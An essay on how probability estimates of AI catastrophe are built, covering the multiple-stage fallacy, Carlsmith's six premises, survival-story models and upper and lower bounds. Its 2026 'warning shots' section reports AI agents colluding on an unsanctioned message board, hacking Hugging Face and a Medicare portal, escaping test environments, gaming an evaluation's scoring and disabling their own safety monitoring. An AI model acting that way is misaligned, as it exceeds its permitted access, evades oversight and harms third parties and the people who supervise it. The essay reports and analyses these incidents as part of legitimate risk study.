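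So the disagreement is largely about whether developers will get to practice. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), three founders of the AI company Mechanize, say they think developers will. They reject the claim in Yudkowsky and Soares's book that humanity gets only one try. They expect AI to pass through many stages between harmless and all-powerful, and compare these to Microsoft, which is hard to shut down but can't take over the world. They also point out that OpenAI's language models became far more controllable from GPT-1 to GPT-5, as the company released them, saw what went wrong and fixed it.

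Yudkowsky and Soares reply that the stages don't remove the problem, because developers can safely test an AI only while it is too weak to kill everyone, and their methods then have to work on one that is strong enough to do so. Kraus reports that they compare this to expecting a spacecraft to survive near Mars because it passed its tests on Earth. He objects that they don't explain why the divide between the weak and strong AIs should be so sharp.

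Gradual progress gives developers more chances to learn, but the lessons help only if weak systems fail in the same ways as strong ones. Also, a company that fixes problems A, B and C after they appear hasn't shown that it would catch problem D in advance, as it would need to if D were fatal.

Even people on Soares's side don't treat the number of requirements as decisive. Bensinger writes in *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* (Machine Intelligence Research Institute, 2023) that the disjunctive argument is not a conclusive case for a high risk, because NASA's rocket launches also need many things to go right at once and usually succeed. He thinks the argument mainly shows how someone could reasonably arrive at a high estimate if the other evidence pointed that way.

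### The case for ruin has requirements of its own

Kraus, a critic of the 2025 book, says that its case depends on three open questions: how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would overthrow humanity, and what people will do before anyone builds superhuman AI. If the book's conclusion requires pessimistic answers to all three, it is a conjunction, no matter how many paths to failure the book describes within it.

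This limits how confident anyone can be. Kraus reports that Yudkowsky once told the journalist Kevin Roose that he had a 99.5% chance of being killed by AI. If that outcome needs three pessimistic answers to be true, then by the extension rule each must be at least 99.5% likely. If each answer had an 80% chance of being true, given the ones before it, the chance that all three were true would be about 51%.

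Defenders can reply that there are several reasons to expect some of these requirements to be met. Bensinger argues that AI could overtake human scientists through speed, mathematical ability or sheer numbers of copies, and that any one of these would be enough. He also says that not all of his ten reasons for worry have to be true for the risk to be high. This reply supports the claim that AI will become very capable more than the claim that alignment will fail, for which the evidence is mostly analogies with evolution and other kinds of engineering. Kraus observes that evolution had no engineers who could pause it, test the results and make changes.

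### Warning shots in 2026

One claim behind Soares's pessimism is now partly testable. In 2022 he called it wishful thinking to expect an AI "warning shot", a serious but survivable incident, to make people take the danger seriously. He and Yudkowsky repeat the point in the online supplement to their book, writing that humanity "isn't great at responding to shocks". Kraus objected that such a sweeping statement would need a book of its own.

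In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The evaluator METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the evaluation was scored.

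People did respond to the break-in. OpenAI called it a warning shot, and California sued the company on November 16, alleging that inadequate safeguards had made the attack foreseeable (*California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*, Los Angeles Times, November 2026). Fortune reported in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents...* (October 2026) that by mid-October OpenAI had published 19 cases of misbehavior by its agents. Reuters reported in December that the European Commission planned to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, both of which had disclosed that agents got out of test environments and hacked other systems.

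In September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill in the US Congress to ban superintelligent AI and pause advanced AI development. The news site Transformer, in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (November 2026), judged that strong AI legislation had become much more likely after the midterm elections, in which pro-safety campaign groups did well. It added that few people had based their vote on AI, so the break-in may have contributed little to this change.

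Some evidence also supports Soares's view. The Sanders and Casar bill has not become law, and any new law would need President Trump's signature. An OpenAI agent breached an Australian Medicare data portal in June, but the government didn't hear of it until September (Information Age, *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*, November 2026). In October, OpenAI described two more recent cases in which agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring (ABC News, *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*, October 2026). When leaders of several AI companies publicly supported slowing down, chatbot subscribers sued the companies, alleging an illegal agreement (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, September 2026).

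After less than five months, there is a lawsuit without a verdict, an investigation that has yet to open and a bill that hasn't passed. The response has been faster than Soares's comparison with COVID would suggest, but he predicted that it would be incompetent, and it is too early to judge that. The incident was also fairly mild, and a deadlier one might produce a stronger or more panicked response.

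### When a remedy for one path worsens another

Barak worries about panic in particular. His list of bad outcomes is wider than Soares's. Besides misaligned AI, it includes terrorists or criminals using AI to cause a catastrophe, a few people using it to seize power, and authoritarian countries using it to dominate democracies. The last item is a "hot mess", his term for many smaller problems combining. He thinks this is the most likely way for the arrival of AGI to go badly.

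In one of his examples, the response to a warning shot is a step toward disaster. A terrorist group uses AI in an attack that is serious but not catastrophic. The US government panics and bars the public from all new models, so that only AI companies and national security agencies can use the best ones. China begins a secret program of its own. Each side fears the other, and eventually one of them believes it has a temporary lead and is tempted to strike first.

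Barak describes the underlying conflict as control versus distribution. Restricting access to powerful AI makes misuse harder, but it also concentrates power in the hands of those who keep access. Spreading AI widely has the opposite effects. Suppose misuse and a seizure of power each have a 10% chance of causing disaster, and that they can't both happen. A restriction that cuts the risk from misuse to 4% seems to lower the total from 20% to 14%. But if it also raises the risk of a disastrous seizure of power to 13%, the total falls only to 17%, and if it raises that risk to 17%, the total rises to 21%.

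Sotala's advice to deal with every path is therefore harder to follow than it sounds, because people can't always block the paths one at a time. Barak favors measures that help against several paths, or that help against one with few side effects on the others. Better technical safety would reduce the danger from misaligned AI and make it safer to give courts, legislatures and the press strong AI systems for overseeing governments. Screening orders for synthetic DNA would make biological attacks harder without restricting who can use AI.

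## Risk estimates built from lists of conditions

Soares's 2022 list contains no probabilities. Other writers have made their own lists, assigned a probability to each condition, and multiplied the probabilities. Their estimates of the risk of AI catastrophe range from well under 1% to over 75%. Much of that range reflects disagreement about AI, but some of it comes from the choice of list.

### Six premises and a 5% risk

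*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) builds its estimate from six premises about the years up to 2070. They concern AI systems that outperform the best humans at tasks such as scientific research and military strategy, make and carry out plans, and understand what they would gain from power over people. The last premise is about existential catastrophe, roughly a permanent loss of most of humanity's potential. The probability given to each premise assumes that the earlier ones are true. In 2023 the forecasting company Good Judgment asked superforecasters, people with unusually good forecasting records, about the same premises.

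| Premise | Carlsmith, 2021 | Superforecasters, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Such systems become possible and affordable to build | 65% | 80% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 90% |
| Aligned systems are much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 58% |
| Some deployed systems seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 25% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity permanently loses power | 40% | 5% |
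| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 40% |
| Product of the six | 5% | 0.2% |

Carlsmith treats his total as rough. It ranges from about 0.1% to 40% when he uses low and high figures for the premises. Bates reports in *'Dissolving' AI Risk* that Carlsmith later raised the total to about 10% but doesn't seem to have published new figures for the premises. AI has advanced so quickly since 2021 that his 65% for the first premise now looks low. Raising that figure to 100% and keeping the others the same would bring the total to about 8%.

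### Soares's objection

Soares, in *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, agreed that the risk was at least 5% but thought Carlsmith's estimate of 5% was much too low. He blamed the low estimate partly on the multiple-stage fallacy, in which people who want to look reasonably uncertain give each step a probability of about 50%. The total for n steps is then about 1 in 2ⁿ, whatever the subject. Three steps give 12.5% and six give about 1.6%, with Carlsmith's 5% in between.

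Soares then tested himself, starting with a three-step version of the argument from Carlsmith's appendix. He gave the steps 85%, 95% and 95%, for a total of 77%. He guessed that the six-step version would give him a lower total. Even though he was watching for the problem, his total fell by eight percentage points, to 69%.

Eight percentage points is small compared with the gap between 5% and 77%, which Soares took as a sign of real disagreement about AI. Carlsmith also gets a total of about 5% with three steps, although he may have chosen those probabilities with his six-premise estimate in mind. Other reviewers who used his six premises gave overall estimates from 0.00002% to 65%. The estimate evidently depends much more on the probabilities people give the steps than on the number of steps.

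Carlsmith had also estimated how likely each of his premises was to be false. Soares thought this didn't avoid the fallacy, because it makes survival a disjunction in which any one false premise is enough. Someone who gives each of six premises a 50% chance of being false will conclude that survival is 98% likely. Soares wanted a list of conditions that survival requires, and gave an example with made-up numbers: at least 20 years to prepare (50%), a fairly easy alignment problem (75%) and a research culture that approaches alignment seriously and competently (60%). The chance of all three is 22.5%.

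In replies alongside Soares's comments, Carlsmith pointed out that humanity might survive even if not all three conditions were met. If it always survived when they were met and had a 30% chance otherwise, its overall chance would be about 46%. He also defended long lists in some cases, giving the example of being struck by lightning while a shark eats you, shortly after you win the lottery, which requires several unlikely events. Where a common cause links the steps, he would make it a separate premise, and he suggested "general civilizational incompetence" as a candidate.

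Eli Lifland makes a related complaint in *Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*. Carlsmith asks whether humanity avoids catastrophe, whereas Lifland would ask whether it reaches a state in which catastrophe is extremely unlikely. A world that reaches 2070 unharmed but still in danger would meet only Carlsmith's standard.

### Optional steps and stale probabilities

Two of the errors Yudkowsky described can distort these totals. One is treating an optional step as required, and the other is estimating a later step's probability without accounting for what the earlier steps would have revealed.

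Catastrophe may not require Carlsmith's second and third premises. Someone might build a dangerous system out of scientific curiosity, without a strong incentive, or deploy one by accident. Someone might get alignment wrong even if it is easy. Without those two premises, the other four multiply to 16%, but this is too high, because Carlsmith chose the later figures on the assumption that alignment is hard. He doubts that routes outside his premises account for more than half of the risk. If they account for exactly half, the total doubles to about 10%.

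The other error is harder to spot, as a 2025 estimate shows. The blogger Bentham's Bulldog, reviewing Yudkowsky and Soares's book, put the chance that misaligned AI kills or disempowers everyone at 2.6%. He saw five ways to avoid this and gave each a probability on the assumption that the others had failed:

- Nobody ever builds superintelligent agents (10%).
- Ordinary training makes them safe enough (70%).
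- Better alignment methods do (70%).
- A near miss leads people to shut the dangerous systems down (60%).
- The AI is unable to defeat humanity (20%).

Disaster requires all five stages to fail, so its chance is 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.8, or about 2.6%. He added that even someone who thinks each stage has a 90% chance of failing should put the chance of disaster at only 59%.

Max Harms, an alignment researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, quotes that remark as an example of the multiple-stage fallacy. Bentham's Bulldog answers that he did condition each figure on the failure of the other stages, and that people also make the opposite mistake and don't multiply at all. Harms replies that a forecaster can say "given the earlier stages" and still not update far enough.

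The two 70% figures may depend on each other. If ordinary training has failed to make AI safe, alignment is probably harder than people hoped, so better methods are less likely to work too. Bentham's Bulldog may have already allowed for this. If he hadn't, and the correct figures were 40% for better methods and 40% for a shutdown, the total risk would be 7.8%, three times his estimate.

Harms also shows how the same procedure can exaggerate a danger. Suppose someone asks how likely humanity is to survive superintelligent AI in each of the next hundred years, and answers 99% every time because they have no better estimate. Multiplying those answers gives a 63% chance of disaster over the century. Harms adds that Bentham's Bulldog's list leaves out some routes to disaster, such as people deliberately using an obedient AI to kill. Bentham's Bulldog's 2.6% excludes catastrophes that don't involve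 misalignment, which he estimates separately at about 8%.

### "Dissolving" AI risk

Bates, a health economist who posts as Froolow, got an even lower headline estimate, 1.6%, from a survey. He asked 42 readers of blogs and forums where people discuss AI risk for probabilities based on Carlsmith's steps, this time assuming that someone invents AGI. A computer then picked one person's answer at random for each step, multiplied the six answers and repeated this 5,000 times. Slightly more than half of the results were below 3%.

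He borrowed the method from a 2018 paper on why humanity sees no aliens. The method produces low estimates because a single low answer greatly reduces the product, and a high answer cannot offset it. Four answers of 60% and one of 10% multiply to about 1.3%, and a sixth answer of 100% leaves that unchanged.

Part of the drop comes from how Bates summarized the results. His 1.6% is a geometric mean of the odds, which gives low values more weight than an ordinary average. If there is an even chance that the true risk is 1% or 49%, a person deciding how to bet should use 25%, but the geometric mean of the odds gives about 9%. Some forecasters prefer the geometric mean for combining different people's opinions. Bates cares more about the spread of results than about any single figure.

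The method also combines one person's answer to the first step with another person's answer to the second. This removes any correlation between a person's answers, and Bates accepts that the method is fragile when such correlations exist.

Several readers objected that AI risk is more disjunctive than Carlsmith's model allows. One argued that even if most developers had a safe way to build AI, somebody would try something else. Bates answered that people who believe this should publish their own model instead of calling the existing one biased. He had searched for models with explicit steps and probabilities and found only Carlsmith's and ten reviews that put new numbers into it.

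The challenge is fair, but another reader, who agreed that the survey's result was too low, warned that the same survey with a disjunctive model like Soares's would probably overestimate the risk, which would be just as bad. The warning fits the experiments in which people's estimates rose when someone listed specific ways an event could happen.

### Totals and components from the same people

Bates also asked his 42 respondents directly for the chance that an out-of-control AGI causes a catastrophe. The superforecasters gave an overall probability that all six of Carlsmith's premises are true. In both surveys, the direct estimate was higher than the product of the probabilities for the individual steps.

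| Group | Total, asked directly | Product of the group's step figures |
|---|---|---|
| All 42 respondents to Bates | 23.2% | 18.7% |
| The 14 who called themselves experts, at least marginally | 39.1% | 29.6% |
| Superforecasters, 2023 | 1% | 0.2% |

The multiple-stage fallacy would produce this result, but so would several other things. People tend to overestimate conjunctions, as Bar-Hillel's bets on seven red marbles in a row suggest, so the direct answers could be the wrong ones. Bates's direct question also covered catastrophes that don't follow his six steps.

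The gap could appear even if every individual were consistent. Suppose one person gives each of two steps a 90% probability, for 81% overall, and another gives each step 10%, for 1% overall. Their overall estimates average 41%, but their estimates for each step average 50%, and the product of those averages is 25%. Looking at a single person's estimates avoids this problem. Daniel Kokotajlo, who reviewed Carlsmith's report, gave step probabilities that multiply to 44% and an overall estimate of 65%. He was worried about the multiple-stage fallacy, so he may have raised the overall estimate on purpose.

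Both surveys used a list of steps that must all happen for a catastrophe to occur. Neither asked people to estimate the chance of each of several separate paths to catastrophe and then the chance of at least one, so the surveys don't show whether people underestimate AI risk when any one of several paths would be enough.

The superforecasters' low figures also depend on the question. They gave a 40% chance of AGI by 2070 and, if that happens, a 6% chance of existential catastrophe from out-of-control AGI by 2200. Together these imply at least a 2.4% chance of such a catastrophe by 2200, compared with the 1% they gave for Carlsmith's premises by 2070.

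Superforecasters' record on AI is mixed at best. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that superforecasters in another project gave chances of only 9.3%, 7.2% and 20.1% to the scores AI later reached on three benchmarks. Experts in the field gave better estimates, but these were also too low. This is a reason to distrust superforecasters on how fast AI improves. It matters less for their disagreement with Carlsmith, because they gave higher probabilities than he did for AI's arrival and much lower ones for AI taking power.

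### Four survival stories

In *AI Survival Stories*, the philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne build a model around four ways humanity could avoid destruction by AI over the next few thousand years. They count extinction, near-extinction and a severe loss of human autonomy as destruction.

- Technical plateau: scientific barriers stop AI from becoming extremely powerful.
- Cultural plateau: humanity bans the research that would make it so.
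- Alignment: extremely powerful AI has goals that keep it from destroying humanity.
- Oversight: people can reliably detect and disable any AI that does aim to destroy humanity.

Any one of these four stories is enough to avoid doom. To find the chance of doom, Cappelen and colleagues multiply the chance that the first story fails by the chance that the second fails given that the first has, and so on through the fourth. The calculation has the same form as Bentham's Bulldog's, but they use it to argue that the risk is serious.

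The table shows the result if all four stories are equally likely to succeed. Its last column uses the same numbers for a different model, in which survival requires four steps to all go right.

| Chance of success for each | Doom if any one is enough for survival | Doom if survival needs all four |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 66% | 99.99% |
| 50% | 6.25% | 93.75% |
| 90% | 0.01% | 34% |

At 50%, the estimated chance of doom is about 6% under one model and about 94% under the other. The right column depends on facts about the four items. A worldwide ban that lasted thousands of years would protect humanity without any progress on alignment, so it belongs in the middle column. But Harms says that his institute hopes for a ban mainly to give alignment research time to catch up. A temporary ban would protect humanity only if the research then succeeded, so the ban and the research would be steps on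 a single path.

The models can also be combined. Many of the conditions on Soares's list are requirements of the alignment story. Suppose that story needs four steps, each with a 50% chance, so it has only about a 6% chance of success, while the other three stories keep their 50% chances. The probability of doom then rises from 6% to about 12%. A long list of requirements for alignment lowers the chance of survival much less if humanity could also survive in other ways.

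Cappelen and colleagues think the stories in which humanity survives advanced AI are weak. Heavy investment and rapid progress count against a technical plateau, and competition between developers makes a ban hard to agree on. AI systems may want the same resources as people, and nobody can make oversight perfectly reliable. They conclude that an optimist would need unreasonable confidence in these stories to rule out a significant risk. To bring the risk of catastrophe below 1% with four equally likely stories, each needs a chance of at least 68% even after the others have failed. That is a high probability for a permanent global ban, though a person could also reach 1% by being very confident in just one story.

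Someone with no idea how likely the stories are might give each a 50% chance and put the chance of doom at 6%. Grossi (2025), in *What are the odds?*, argues that doom is more likely than this kind of indifference first suggests, because of how the layers of safety relate to each other. A common cause can have that effect. If a person thinks the three rows of the table are equally likely to be right, each story still has a 50% chance on average, but the average chance of doom is 24%, mostly because of the row in which all four stories are weak.

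### Upper and lower bounds

The philosopher Leonard Dung, replying to Cappelen and colleagues, argues that estimates of doom based on lists of survival stories tend to be too high because the lists leave some stories out. Dung's example is a world with many superhuman AI systems, most of them misaligned, in which none can take over because the others would stop it. Cappelen and colleagues count this as oversight, but a person estimating the chance of human oversight probably won't have considered it. Adding "any other way to survive" to the list doesn't solve the problem, since nobody can judge the probability of scenarios they haven't thought of.

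Lists of destruction stories, like Carlsmith's, have the opposite weakness, because a missing route to disaster makes the total too low. Dung therefore treats the two kinds of list as bounds:

P(all the steps of a destruction story happen) ≤ P(doom) ≤ P(all the survival stories fail)

Both inequalities follow from the extension rule, because doom includes every case in which the destruction story comes true, and survival includes every case in which a survival story does.

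But they hold for the true probabilities, and a forecaster has only estimates. Suppose each of the four survival stories really has a 20% chance, given that the others fail, but a cautious forecaster says 50%. The supposed upper bound is then 6%, while the true chance that all four fail is 41%. Even if the forecaster had forgotten a fifth story with a 20% chance, the true risk of doom would still be 33%. Soares's complaint about Carlsmith therefore applies to survival stories too. Both calculations multiply probabilities that lead toward doom, so habitually choosing middling numbers can push down the upper bound as well as the lower one.

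Dung suggests checking whether the lower bound comes out above the upper bound, in which case at least one estimate is wrong. Soares's three steps would make doom at least 77% likely, whereas Bentham's Bulldog's five escapes would make doom from misaligned AI at most 2.6% likely, so at least one of them must be badly wrong, though the check doesn't show which. AI as Normal Technology's *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* questions whether any of the specific figures in the policy debate is justified, and whether governments can use them to defend burdensome measures such as restrictions on openly released models. It does not object to forecasting as research.

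Dung's check is more useful when one person fills in both lists. A conflict then shows that the person's estimates are inconsistent, and rechecking the steps may show where.
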